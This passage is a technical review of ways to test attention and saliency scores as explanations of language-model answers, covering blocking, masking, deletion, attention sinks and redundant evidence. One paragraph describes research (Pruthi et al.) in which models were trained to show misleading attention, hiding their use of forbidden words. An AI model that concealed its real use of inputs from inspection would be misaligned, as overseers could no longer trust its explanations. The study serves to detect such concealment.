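Some flow patterns describe how a model processes a prompt but don't explain its mistakes. For example, Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that information in GPT2-XL flows into the label words in the shallow layers and out of them in the deep layers. This pattern appeared on all four of their classification tasks (film review sentiment, question type, news topic and emotion in dialogue), with one labelled example per class in the prompt and 1,000 test inputs per task.

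The researchers didn't separate right answers from wrong ones, but their accuracy figures allow an indirect comparison. GPT2-XL classified 73.3% of the news topics correctly but 15.4% of the emotions, below the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. The layer pattern was similar on both tasks. Information can therefore pass through the label words in the expected way and still lead to a wrong answer.

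To explain the errors, Wang and colleagues measured the distance between the label words' key vectors, which determine how much attention each label gets from the answer position. If two labels have similar keys, the model should have trouble distinguishing them. On the question-type task, this measure correctly identified "Description" and "Entity" as the pair that GPT2-XL confused most. Average flow strength cannot predict which labels the model will confuse.

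The same layer pattern appeared in five models fine-tuned to judge how dangerous a scene is. *Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety Understanding* treats the models' labels for parts of a scene as the counterpart of Wang and colleagues' label words. It also measures the flow from the phrase just before the answer, such as "Final risk level:". In Llama-2-7B, this phrase accounted for 60 to 80% of the measured flow into the final prediction in the shallow and deep layers, so an analysis that left out the template tokens would have missed the largest flow.

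*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) clarifies the distinction between pattern and mistake. The reversal curse is the tendency of a model trained on "A is B" to fail when asked for "B is A". Lin, Fu and colleagues trained models on sentences about invented people, half with the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of…") and half with the description first. They then asked the models multiple-choice questions from name to description and from description to name.

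LLaMA2-7B answered about 65% of the questions correctly when the training sentences put the name first, but only 27 to 28% when they put the description first, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing. Even in the second case, the model could usually produce the name from the description when it had no options to choose from.

To find out why, Lin and colleagues used Wang and colleagues' saliency score to compare the flow from names and from descriptions to the answer position. They averaged the scores over the tokens of each name or description, and took the highest average when the prompt contained several names or descriptions. They tested LLaMA2-7B and 13B on 5,900 questions about real celebrities, and used another 2,400 questions to test versions trained on the invented people. In the middle and later layers, the flow was much stronger from names than from descriptions, whether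 the names were in the question or in the options.

Lin and colleagues conclude that models start from names when they recall facts about people. A model that learned a fact only in the direction from description to name would then fail to recall it, because it starts from the name. The researchers found the same preference when they asked models to write a relevant fact before answering. On the celebrity questions, LLaMA2-7B began that fact with a name at least 96% of the time.

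The models answered between 94.3 and 99.8% of the celebrity questions correctly but got many of the questions about invented people wrong. The flow from names dominated in both cases, so a strong flow from names doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. According to Lin and colleagues, the model uses the same procedure each time, and the result depends on what it learned in training. Their explanation could be correct even if a comparison found no difference between the flows for right and wrong answers.

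Taking the highest average favours whichever kind of text appears more often. In questions that give a name and ask for a description, the name still had the stronger flow, even though there were four descriptions and only one name, which makes the result more convincing. The difference in length makes it less convincing, because a long description contains many words such as "the" and "of" that can pull down its average. Lin and colleagues repeated the training with names about as long as the descriptions, and the gap in accuracy remained. However, they didn't measure the flows in that experiment, so part of the difference in flow could still come from length.

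### Failed reasoning traces

Xu and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same prompts, so differences in passage, question or options can't explain their result, though they might explain METER's. A reasoning model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on another because it samples its words at random.

They report two patterns in the failed attempts, shown in charts without a table of values. In the first, which they call shallow lock-in, information in the shallow layers flowed strongly from each reasoning step to itself, with little flow from the question. In the second, which they call deep decay, the flow from the reasoning to the final summary in the deep layers faded faster than in successful attempts, and the summary drew mostly on itself and the last few steps.

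StepFlow is meant to repair both. In the bottom quarter of the layers, it reserves a minimum share of attention, set no higher than 15%, for the question while the model reasons and for the reasoning while the model writes the summary. In the top quarter, it adds a small multiple of the previous step's average value vector to the first token of each new step. The model needs no further training but takes about a third more time per token.

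The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of difficult competition problems in mathematics. The middle column is for a prompt that asks the model to make a plan before solving the problem:

| Model | Unchanged | Planning prompt | StepFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-32B | 54.9% | 59.5% | 66.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 62.0% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 40.0% | 44.0% | 48.0% |

StepFlow improved the answers, but this doesn't by itself confirm the diagnosis. The planning prompt doesn't target shallow lock-in or deep decay, yet it achieved 39 to 56% of StepFlow's gain. Making a model attend more to the question could improve its answers even if too little attention to the question didn't cause the original mistakes.

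Xu and colleagues argue that the gains are specific to the layers they identified. StepFlow worked best on the bottom and top quarters of the layers, and R1-Distill-32B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 62.3% when they extended it to the bottom and top halves. But they didn't try it on the middle layers alone, or swap its two parts so that each acted on the wrong end of the network. Accuracy could have fallen only because the intervention was larger.

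They also classified the mistakes that StepFlow corrected. About 72% were failures to carry information forward, such as dropping a term or forgetting a premise, and 10 to 14% were conceptual errors. This fits the diagnosis, but the paper doesn't report how common each type was among all the original mistakes. If failures to carry information forward also made up 72% of those, StepFlow corrected them at the same rate as the other mistakes.

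The test with random step boundaries gives more support. On a set of graduate-level science questions, StepFlow raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 65.2% to 70.3%. With boundaries at random positions, accuracy rose only to 66.8%. Most of the gain therefore depended on placing the boundaries at the actual steps, though almost a third remained with random ones. Xu and colleagues call the causal link between the patterns and the improvement suggestive.

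They sampled 16 answers to each of the 30 AIME problems and report a 95% interval of 58 to 66% for the unchanged GPT-OSS-20B. Treating all 480 answers as independent would give about the same interval. But answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together, so resampling whole problems would probably give a much wider interval.

The paper's main example of a repaired answer also has a scoring problem. The question asks for the ratio of two planets' temperatures, and both the failed and the repaired attempt derive a formula that gives 0.83, which is option C. The failed attempt then answers A, while the repaired one answers B, 0.75, which the paper counts as correct. If the paper prints the options in the right order, both attempts were wrong.

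Researchers can tie an intervention more closely to the score that suggested it. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, gave LLaMA-7B examples of letter strings labelled 1 if they had more than five letters and 0 otherwise. In a middle layer, saliency was highest between the example labels and the prompt's last token. They then copied the model's vectors at those labels into a second prompt, whose examples had random labels.

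On strings of the letters a and b, accuracy in the second prompt reached 66%, compared with 78% for the original prompt and 50% for guessing. Copying the vector at the last token instead gave 61% at best. The test therefore supports the claim that high-saliency positions carry information about the rule. A comparable test of Xu and colleagues' diagnosis would copy vectors from a successful attempt into a failed one at the steps where the flow differs.

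### How to read a correct-versus-wrong table

1. Find the number of right and wrong answers behind each column, and the label used for the loss. If the loss is for the correct letter, expect higher raw scores for wrong answers.
2. If the values are shares, compute ratios between flows into the same segment. A difference that disappears, as it did for METER's counterfactual questions, probably comes from another flow in the total.
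3. Read 20 or so wrong answers next to the passage. Look for mistakes in the answer key and note which kinds of option the model chose.
4. Compare flows into the same option in prompts where the model chose it and prompts where it didn't. This separates the effect of the option's wording from the effect of the choice.
5. Compare right and wrong answers to the same question if the model samples its answers. Otherwise, match them by confidence, passage length and evidence length.
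6. Resample whole questions to get an interval for the difference, keeping all answers to a question together.
7. Check where the indirect routes are. If the flow from evidence to question is part of a remainder, a low evidence flow is not enough to conclude that the model ignored the passage.
8. Treat any difference that is left as a hypothesis about a particular connection, and write down what should happen to the answers if someone blocks it.

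## Testing a score by blocking attention or removing text

Attention blocking tests whether a particular connection supported the answer. If the messages from the permit sentence to option B supported the answer, blocking them should make B less likely. Deleting the sentence from the prompt tests the broader claim that the answer depended on that sentence by any route.

### How to block a connection

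1. Choose the source tokens and the target tokens. For the flow from evidence to option, the sources are the tokens of the permit sentence and the targets are the tokens of the option.
2. Choose the layers.
3. Run the prompt again while preventing the targets from attending to the sources in those layers. Leave all other connections open.
4. Measure how the answer's probability changes in each prompt, and how accuracy changes over all prompts.
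5. Repeat the test with an equal number of randomly chosen source tokens, using several random draws.

Blocking a single layer often does too little, because the same information can pass in the next one. In *From Senses to Decisions*, the researchers blocked seven consecutive layers at a time and moved this window through the network. The resulting curve shows roughly where a connection matters. They measured the relative change in the probability of the model's answer:

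$$\Delta p=\frac{p_{\text{blocked}}-p_{\text{base}}}{p_{\text{base}}}$$

Accuracy alone can miss large effects. In the earlier example of a confident answer, removing the evidence lowered the probability of B from 0.99 to 0.64, a $\Delta p$ of −0.35, but accuracy didn't change because B was still the most likely answer. The difference between two logits is even better than $\Delta p$ because it has no upper limit. A probability of 0.99 can hardly rise, so $\Delta p$ would be close to zero for an intervention that made the model even more certain.

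The researchers also tested only questions that the model had answered correctly. In such a sample, every changed answer lowers accuracy, and any disturbance may change answers that were right by a narrow margin. The random control therefore has to use the same prompts.

Blocking the same number of tokens can disturb the computation by different amounts. If the evidence receives 30% of an option's attention and the random tokens receive 3%, blocking the evidence interferes much more, whatever the tokens mean. A second control can instead use random tokens whose total attention weight matches that of the evidence. The random draws should exclude attention sinks, which should be tested separately.

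### Zeroing a weight or masking a score

An analyst can block a connection in two common ways. One is to set the attention weight to zero after the softmax, which removes the connection's contribution and leaves the other weights unchanged. The other is to set the attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, as the causal mask does. This also makes the weight zero, but the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to one.

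The saliency score estimates the size of the first effect. To derive the second, take one row of one head. Let $a_k$ be the weight on token $k$ and $g_k$ the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. Masking token $j$ removes $a_j$ and multiplies every other weight by $1/(1-a_j)$:

$$\Delta a_j=-a_j,\qquad \Delta a_k=\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\,a_k\quad(k\neq j)$$

To first order, the loss changes by the sum of these changes times their gradients. With $\bar g=\sum_k a_k g_k$, the average gradient weighted by attention, this gives

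$$\Delta\mathcal L\approx -a_jg_j+\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\left(\bar g-a_jg_j\right)=\frac{a_j(\bar g-g_j)}{1-a_j}$$

Zeroing depends on $g_j$ alone, whereas masking depends on how $g_j$ compares with the average. Suppose an option token attends to a sink, an evidence token and one other token:

| Token | Weight | Gradient | Saliency score | Loss change if zeroed | Loss change if masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
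| Sink | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Evidence | 0.3 | −2 | 0.6 | +0.60 | +0.64 |
| Other | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.17 |

The average gradient is $0-0.6+0.1=-0.5$. The two methods give nearly the same result for the evidence but not for the sink, which has a saliency score of zero even though masking it has the largest effect in the table. Masking the sink lowers the loss by raising the weight on the evidence from 0.3 to 0.75, although the sink itself contributed nothing. A random control that included the sink could make unrelated tokens look as important as the evidence.

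Ordinary software can compute the masking estimate from the same backward pass. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score before the softmax is $a_j(g_j-\bar g)$, so the estimate is this gradient divided by $-(1-a_j)$. For a set of tokens $J$ with a total weight of $a_J$ and a weighted average gradient of $\bar g_J$, the formula keeps its form:

$$\Delta\mathcal L\approx\frac{a_J(\bar g-\bar g_J)}{1-a_J}$$

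The analyst applies it to each head separately and adds up the results. It becomes unreliable when $a_J$ is close to one, because masking then changes the other weights too much. For example, if the masked tokens held 98% of the attention, the other weights grow fiftyfold.

Zeroing is therefore the natural way to check a saliency score. Masking comes closer to testing how the model would behave if the target tokens could not see the sources. Published descriptions differ on which method was used, so anyone repeating these experiments should check the code. *From Senses to Decisions* puts minus infinity into the mask. Wang et al., Li et al. and Luo et al. write that they set entries of the attention matrix to zero, which, taken literally, means zeroing after the softmax.

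### Blocking the evidence in METER

Li and colleagues blocked attention from the options to the evidence in Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. They divided the network at layer 24 because the flow from the evidence had levelled off by then. Blocking this attention in layers 1 to 24 cut accuracy on discovery questions from 82.7% to 57.9%, while accuracy stayed near 53% on intervention questions and was largely unaffected on counterfactual questions. Blocking it in layers 25 to 36 did not change accuracy on any of the three types.

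The drop for discovery is about 124 answers out of 500, far more than chance would explain. The paper describes no control with random tokens, so some of the drop could come from interfering with 24 layers at once. The result for intervention questions counts against this explanation, since general damage to the model should have lowered accuracy there too.

With the connection blocked, the model's accuracy on discovery questions was still almost three times the 20% expected from guessing. The evidence could still reach the final colon directly or through the question, and the model could rule out some options without the evidence.

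Li and colleagues take the intervention result as confirmation that the model neglects the passage on harder questions, although they blocked only one connection. Masking the evidence from every later token in every layer could test this broader claim, and is equivalent to deleting the evidence while leaving a gap in the position numbers.

Stable accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. This matters because Li and colleagues don't make clear whether they blocked all five options or only the one the model had selected. If they blocked only the selected option, this would usually put the correct option at a disadvantage on discovery questions, because the wrong ones could still draw on the evidence, and so exaggerate the drop in accuracy. On intervention questions, nearly half of the selected options were wrong, so blocking only those options would turn some wrong answers into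 right ones and offset part of the loss. Blocking all five options would avoid these distortions, and reporting how many answers changed would reveal any changes hidden by stable accuracy.

The lack of effect in the last 12 layers fits the view that information from the evidence has reached the options by layer 24. But it is a weak test, because information that enters an option so late has few layers left to reach the colon. Measuring changes in the answer's probability would be more informative than finding that accuracy is unchanged.

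### Random controls and finer measures

Wang and colleagues ran the kind of control that METER lacks. In GPT2-XL and the larger GPT-J (6 billion parameters), they blocked the label words in their prompts from attending to the text before them, in either the first five or the last five layers, and did the same to random non-label words. Blocking the label words in the first five layers had by far the largest effect. Blocking random words made little difference, as did blocking the label words in the last five layers, even when they extended the late blocking to more layers.

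They measured the effect of blocking in two ways. Label loyalty is the share of inputs for which the model gives the same label with and without blocking. Word loyalty takes the five most likely next words with and without blocking, and divides the number of words the two lists share by the number of distinct words across both.

One news item shows why the second measure is useful. Without blocking, the model's five most likely words were "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human". With the first five layers blocked, they were a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A". The model no longer seemed likely to answer with a label, but label loyalty showed no change because "World" was still the most likely of the four labels. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions has the same weakness if the analyst compares only the letters A to E.

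Blocking tests whether a connection is necessary, while Wang and colleagues' experiment with stored vectors, mentioned earlier, tests whether the label words and formatting are sufficient. With these vectors, GPT-J gave the same label as with the full prompt 89% of the time. With vectors for random words in place of the label words, the labels matched 49% of the time, but the best of 20 random sets reached 71%. That set's accuracy was 52.3%, compared with 55.6% for the label words and 56.8% for the full prompt. So some other words also carry much of the information, which an experiment that blocks only the label words would not reveal.

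Luo and colleagues tested the flow from question to answer in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of factual questions. They blocked all later tokens from attending to the question's key words in layers 1 to $k$, where $k$ is the layer whose vectors a probe reads. They called an answer question-anchored if the block changed the probe's prediction, and answer-anchored if it did not. Blocking random words of the question had a negligible effect.

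They report that the probe's probabilities changed sharply in the first group and hardly at all in the second. This is weaker evidence for two separate mechanisms than it seems, because they defined the groups by whether blocking changed the verdict. Even if dependence on the question varied smoothly across answers, this split would produce one group with large changes and one with small changes.

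Their other experiments avoid some of this circularity by applying a different intervention to the same groups. When they replaced the key words of a question with those from another question, the probe's output flipped much more often in the question-anchored group. When they deleted the question and kept the answer, the probe's output changed substantially in that group and stayed nearly the same in the other. This second result is less surprising, because deleting a question is similar to blocking it. All of these results concern the probe's output on a finished answer. They don't show whether the model needed the question to write that answer, which it almost certainly did.

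### When strong attention carries nothing

Blocking can also show that a conspicuous connection is irrelevant. In *From Senses to Decisions*, the last token's attention to the video rises sharply at layer 31 of the 3-billion-parameter model and stays high to the end. The researchers masked this attention and measured accuracy on questions with four options:

| Blocked from layer 31 to the end | Accuracy |
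|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.24% |
| Attention from the last token to the video | 42.24% |
| Attention from all text to the video | 42.31% |
| Attention from all text to the video and the sound | 42.52% |

The attention weights fell mostly on sinks, and the answers didn't depend on them. An analyst who read the weights as influence would have wrongly concluded that the model uses the video again just before it answers.

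With the moving window, blocking attention from the question to the video and sound lowered the answer's probability most in the middle layers, and blocking attention from the last token to the question lowered it most in the late layers. Blocking the direct connection from video or sound to the last token had almost no effect. The question segment in this experiment includes the answer options, so the result doesn't establish how much of the video and sound information would pass through the question's own wording in a benchmark like METER, which treats question and options separately.

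The researchers then removed all the video and sound tokens after layer 26 and all the question tokens, except the options, after layer 29. Accuracy on speech recognition fell from 50.25% to 49.75%, and accuracy on visual recognition stayed at 46.6%. This is a stronger test than blocking one connection because it blocks every later connection from those tokens at once.

Blocking attention can also show whether that attention helps or hurts the answer. In prompts with several separate images and sound clips, blocking the last token's attention to the letters of the wrong options raised the probability of the right option. The saliency score would not show this because it has no sign.

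### Removing text

Deleting a sentence needs no access to the attention weights, only to the probability of the answer. *ContextCite* and *AttriBoT* both study this approach for models that answer questions about long texts. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, describe the simplest version, leave-one-out scoring. For a context $C$, a question $Q$ and a response $R$, the score of sentence $s_i$ is

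$$\text{score}(s_i)=\log p(R\mid C,Q)-\log p(R\mid C\setminus s_i,Q)$$

If deleting the permit sentence lowers the probability of B from 0.9 to 0.3, its score is 1.1. A negative score means the sentence made the answer less likely. A text with $n$ sentences takes $n+1$ runs.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, in *ContextCite*, delete many sentences at a time. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw random subsets of the sentences, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
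2. For each subset, compute the probability $p$ of the original response and convert it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts this value from which sentences were present.
4. Use the weight of each sentence in the linear model as its score.

The fitting method, LASSO, pushes small weights to zero, which suits the problem because few sentences usually matter. On Natural Questions, a set of search queries paired with Wikipedia articles, the average article had 103 sentences. For 95% of the statements that Llama-3-8B generated, at most six sentences changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more when deleted alone. As a result, 32 random subsets were enough for useful scores.

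Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies the text that caused a response, from corroborative attribution, which identifies text that supports it. METER's evidence labels are corroborative, because annotators marked the text that justifies the correct answer. Deletion scores are contributive, so if the model chose the drum machine because it misread the sentence about technical failures, that sentence should get a high score even though it doesn't support the correct answer.

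The paper also compares the scores with two measures that need less compute, average attention and the size of the gradient at the input tokens. It tests each measure by deleting the sentences with the highest scores and recording how far the log-probability of the response falls. Average attention came close to ContextCite in Llama-3-8B but did much worse in Phi-3-mini, so a good result in one model may not hold in another. Neither measure multiplies attention by its gradient, so the comparison doesn't directly test the saliency score. The test also favours methods based on deletion, because by definition no method can beat leave-one-out scoring at finding the single sentence whose removal lowers the log-probability most.

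*AttriBoT* is mostly about making leave-one-out scoring faster. Reusing stored keys and values for the unchanged beginning of each prompt made scoring about 1.6 times as fast. Deleting whole paragraphs first, then scoring sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered, gave a larger speedup. Scoring with a smaller model from the same family gave the largest. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. Combining the methods made scoring more than 300 times as fast.

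A smaller model is useful for finding the important sentences in a long document, but it is a poor choice for explaining why a particular model made a mistake, because it may not make the same one. METER's passages are also short enough that an analyst doesn't need a smaller model to save compute. The Godflesh passage has four sentences, so an analyst can run all 16 combinations of kept and removed sentences on the original model.

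### Backup routes

If blocking a connection has no effect, the information may have taken another route. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found a clear case of this when they asked Gemma 3 27B to rate its confidence in its answer to a trivia question. Several experiments suggested that the line break right after the answer is one place where the model stores this confidence. For example, the reported confidence fell when they replaced the vector there with one from a question the model was less confident about.

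They then blocked attention from the final colon, where the model states its confidence, to that line break, and this had no effect. The prompt had more than a hundred tokens of instructions between the two positions, and the researchers suspected that these tokens were passing the information along. With a much shorter prompt, the same kind of block changed the model's output in up to 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for a control that blocked the token after the line break. The shorter prompt also asked for a digit instead of a verbal category, so its length was not the only difference.

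METER's prompts are similar to the long version, with a question and five options taking up roughly 110 tokens between the passage and the final colon. If blocking the direct connection from the evidence to the colon had no effect, we could conclude little about whether the model used the evidence.

Masking a token before the softmax can strengthen another route for the same information. Suppose an option token attends to a sink with weight 0.6, to the evidence with weight 0.3, and to a question token that already contains the same information with weight 0.1. The gradients of the loss with respect to these weights are 0, −2 and −2. Zeroing the evidence weight after the softmax raises the loss by 0.60. Masking the evidence before the softmax raises it by only 0.51, because the weight on the question token grows from 0.10 to 0.14.

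An analyst can look for backup routes by blocking evidence→option, then evidence→question, then both, and comparing the logit differences. If blocking both has a much larger effect than the sum of the separate effects, each route was compensating for the loss of the other. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of routes, so it is often easier to delete the evidence first. If deleting it also has no effect, there may be no route to look for.

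A model can also get deleted information from text it has already written. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that states that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. Deleting the year of birth from the source may hardly affect the second statement, because the model can still use the first. When a model writes out its reasoning, the analyst should therefore have it regenerate that reasoning after the deletion, or test the reasoning steps as well as the final answer.

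### Redundant evidence

Deleting a sentence blocks every path from it to the answer, but another sentence may contain the same fact. Suppose two sentences in the passage mention the permit issues, and the logit for B rises by 4 points whether one or both are present. Leave-one-out scoring then gives each sentence a score of zero, because deleting one leaves the other in place.

Random subsets handle this better. When the first sentence is present, the logit gain is always 4. When it is absent, the gain is 4 in half of the subsets and 0 in the rest, an average of 2. Without the LASSO penalty, the linear model would therefore give each sentence a weight of 2. It wrongly predicts a further gain from the second mention, but it identifies both sentences. With five mentions, each gets a weight of only 0.25, which the penalty could easily reduce to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting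 aside a few random deletions to check how well the linear model predicts their effects.

Knowledge from training can make a sentence redundant in the same way. If the model learned in training why Godflesh missed the concert, deleting the sentence that gives the reason will change little, even if the model also used it. Running the model without the passage shows how likely the answer already was, which is a better baseline than 20%.

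### Unnatural inputs

Both tests run the model under conditions that were rare or absent in training. Zeroing leaves attention weights in a row that no longer sum to one, while masking preserves the sum but may make some weights several times their usual size. The model may then fail because its internal vectors differ from those in training, rather than because it lacks the evidence.

Kumaran and colleagues offer a way to check this. They measured how far their interventions moved the model's vectors and compared the distance with the ordinary differences between trials. The shifts stayed within the normal range and were about as large at a control position where the interventions had no effect on confidence. They made this comparison for four interventions that add to or replace vectors, and it would also work for blocking.

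Deleting text can change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use three sentences: John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and he sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie. In the Godflesh example, deleting the permit sentence also removes the statement that the band missed its first concert, so the question is about something the passage no longer mentions. Replacing "permit issues" with another cause, such as "a snowstorm", keeps the passage coherent and gives a clearer prediction, because a model that uses the passage should stop choosing B.

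### Comparing the results with saliency

The table gives the most likely interpretation of each combination, assuming that random controls had little effect. "Blocking" means cutting the connection from the evidence to the option, and "deletion" means removing the evidence from the prompt.

| Saliency score | Blocking | Deletion | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Answer less likely | Answer less likely | The answer needed the evidence, and this connection carried at least part of it |
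| High | Little change | Answer less likely | A backup route made up for the blocked connection |
| High | Little change | Little change | Redundant evidence, knowledge from training, or positive and negative products that cancel |
| High | Answer more likely | Answer more likely | The evidence counted against the selected option |
| Low | Answer less likely | Answer less likely | Gradient saturation hid a connection that mattered |
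| Low | Answer less likely | Little change | Blocking disturbed the model, for example by shifting weight away from other useful tokens |
| Low | Little change | Answer less likely | The evidence reached the answer by another route |
| Low | Little change | Little change | The answer didn't need this evidence |

METER's discovery questions fit the first row as far as the published tests show, because the evidence flow was comparatively high and blocking it reduced accuracy. The intervention questions had a lower flow, and blocking it had no visible effect, so they could fit either of the last two rows, which have opposite meanings. Deleting the marked evidence from the 500 passages and asking the intervention questions again would help decide between those rows, and requires one extra run per question.

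## Weighing the objections to attention and saliency as explanations

The dispute over attention as an explanation began in 2019 with small text classifiers, years before today's language models. Most of the arguments concern attention weights alone, and most of the objections to gradients come from work on images or tabular data. Only some of these points apply to the attention-gradient score.

### Different attention, same answer

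In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models with a single attention layer on top of a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions. The tasks included classifying film reviews, news articles and hospital notes, and answering questions about short texts. If attention was a good explanation, they expected it to agree with other measures of a word's importance, and they expected different attention to lead to a different prediction.

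Neither held consistently. The rank correlation between attention and input gradients averaged 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on posts about hockey and baseball. Replacing the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately raised both correlations to about 0.65. This suggests much of the problem came from the BiLSTM, which mixes the whole text into every word's vector.

Jain and Wallace also shuffled the attention weights at random, and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the emphasis moved from "waste" to "was" while the output stayed at 0.01. Hospital notes of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few telltale words decide those cases.

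Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the low correlations convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. The attention layer is trained together with the rest of the network, so weights that someone inserts by hand, separately for each text, may be ones no trained model would produce. They also argued that attention offers one possible explanation, not the only one, so a second set of weights that gives the same output doesn't refute the first.

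Their experiments support part of this reply. Forcing all attention weights to be equal lowered the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news task, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. If a model does equally well without learned attention, we can't use it to test whether attention explains anything. They also retrained the model with eight random seeds and found that on some data, changing the seed alone made the weights vary a lot.

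Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to attend to different words while making similar predictions. They tested these misleading weights in a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the misleading ones. On one hospital task, however, the misleading weights did as well as the originals. The test shows that attention usually picks out informative words, but not that the original model relied on them, because the simpler network is a different model.

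### Does the gradient escape this objection?

In Jain and Wallace's models, the prediction depends on a weighted sum of the words' vectors, so the logit is roughly $\sum_t a_t z_t$, where $a_t$ is the attention weight of word $t$ and $z_t$ is what its vector would contribute at full weight. The gradient of the logit with respect to $a_t$ is simply $z_t$. Suppose a review has three words whose vectors all carry nearly the same negative verdict, and someone swaps the largest and smallest weights:

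| Word | Gradient | Weight | Product | Weight after swap | Product after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "waste" | −4.5 | 0.7 | −3.15 | 0.1 | −0.45 |
| "movie" | −4.6 | 0.2 | −0.92 | 0.2 | −0.92 |
| "was" | −4.7 | 0.1 | −0.47 | 0.7 | −3.29 |
| Total (logit) | | | −4.54 | | −4.66 |

The output stays at about 0.01, but the word with the highest attention-gradient score changes from "waste" to "was". Multiplying attention by the gradient therefore doesn't remove the objection.

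The score isn't wrong, though. Zeroing the weight on "waste" after the softmax would raise the output from 0.01 to 0.20, because a large part of the sum would disappear. Masking "waste" before the softmax would leave the output at 0.01, because the softmax would redistribute its weight to the other two words. This shows up in the gradient with respect to the pre-softmax attention score, $a_t(z_t-\bar z)$, where $\bar z$ is the weighted average. It is 0.03 for "waste" and between −0.01 and −0.02 for the other words. When a high attention-gradient score appears next to a pre-softmax gradient near zero, the head could have attended to other tokens with the same result.

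The correlations from 2019 are weak evidence about current models. Qwen3-4B has more than a thousand attention heads and no recurrent encoder, so attention is the only way for content to move between positions. Changing attention often changes the answer. Zhang and colleagues put three contradictory passwords into one prompt, and the model tended to give the one that appeared first. When they raised the attention scores of the second password's sentence before the softmax, that password's probability rose from about 14% to 40% and it became the answer.

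The mixing does carry over to transformers, where a deep-layer vector also contains content from many tokens. A head may therefore get nearly the same content from several positions.

### Removing weights and hiding them

Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), removed attention weights from trained text classifiers and recorded when the decision changed. Removing larger weights tended to have more effect, but rankings based on gradients predicted the effects better than the weights did. One of those rankings multiplied the gradient by the weight, so this is the closest early test of the attention-gradient score. The results favour that score over plain attention, but only in classifiers with far simpler attention than a language model's.

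A year later, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues trained models, including BERT, to produce misleading attention. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020), they penalized the models for attending to certain words, such as gendered words in a task where gender helped predict the answer. The models learned to put very little attention on those words but still used them.

The attention-gradient score would detect one way a model can use a forbidden word while giving it little attention. A weight of 0.001 on a value vector 500 times the usual length contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on an ordinary vector, and the score depends on that contribution. The score would miss the word's influence, at least in the direct flow, if the model first copied the forbidden content into a permitted token. Deleting the forbidden words from the input detects both. The experiment shows that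 low attention can't prove a word went unused. It doesn't show that models usually use words this way, because ordinary training doesn't penalize attention to particular words.

Bastings and Filippova concluded in *The Elephant in the Interpretability Room* (2020) that researchers who want to know which inputs mattered should use saliency methods, which are designed for that purpose, whereas attention is only one step in the computation. Their argument was about the goals of explanation, and they ran no new experiment. The attention-gradient score combines features of both approaches. It takes a gradient, as saliency methods do, but assigns the result to positions inside the network, where a token no longer represents a single word.

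### Attention sinks and segment totals

Sinks distort attention totals. Suppose the passage opens the prompt and its first token is a sink. A token in the selected option gives 0.6 of its attention to the sink, 0.1 to the 12 evidence tokens and 0.1 to the other 216 passage tokens. If we leave the sink out of the calculation, the average evidence token gets 18 times as much attention as the average non-evidence token. If we count the sink as non-evidence, the ratio falls to 2.6.

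A sink also changes the segments' totals when it belongs to none of them, because a head's weights sum to one. If the sink's weight rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the weight left for all other tokens falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The evidence's weight then falls from 0.1 to 0.05, although it still receives a quarter of what remains.

The gradient partly corrects the first distortion because it depends on the value vector. If the sink's value vector is a tenth as long as the others and, for simplicity, all the vectors point in an equally relevant direction, the sink's contribution falls from 0.6 to 0.06, and the ratio between evidence and non-evidence recovers from 2.6 to 11. If the sink's vector points in a direction that doesn't affect the loss, the ratio recovers completely.

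The second distortion remains because the score multiplies each message by the weight the evidence received, so a stronger sink still shrinks the evidence's messages. That may reflect a real loss of influence, but the sink's own score doesn't show it. It is therefore worth computing the flows with and without the first token and any punctuation that attracts much attention, and reporting the sink's weight separately.

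### Learning which heads to use

Averaging over heads is another reason why attention can look uninformative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give each head its own coefficient. Their method, AT2, scores a source $s$ (a token or sentence) as

$$\tau(s)=\sum_{l,h}\theta_{l,h}\,\bar A_{l,h}(s)$$

where $\bar A_{l,h}(s)$ is the attention that the generated tokens pay to $s$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the generated ones. To learn the coefficients $\theta$, they blocked random halves of the tokens in 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and chose the values that best predicted the change in the response's probability.

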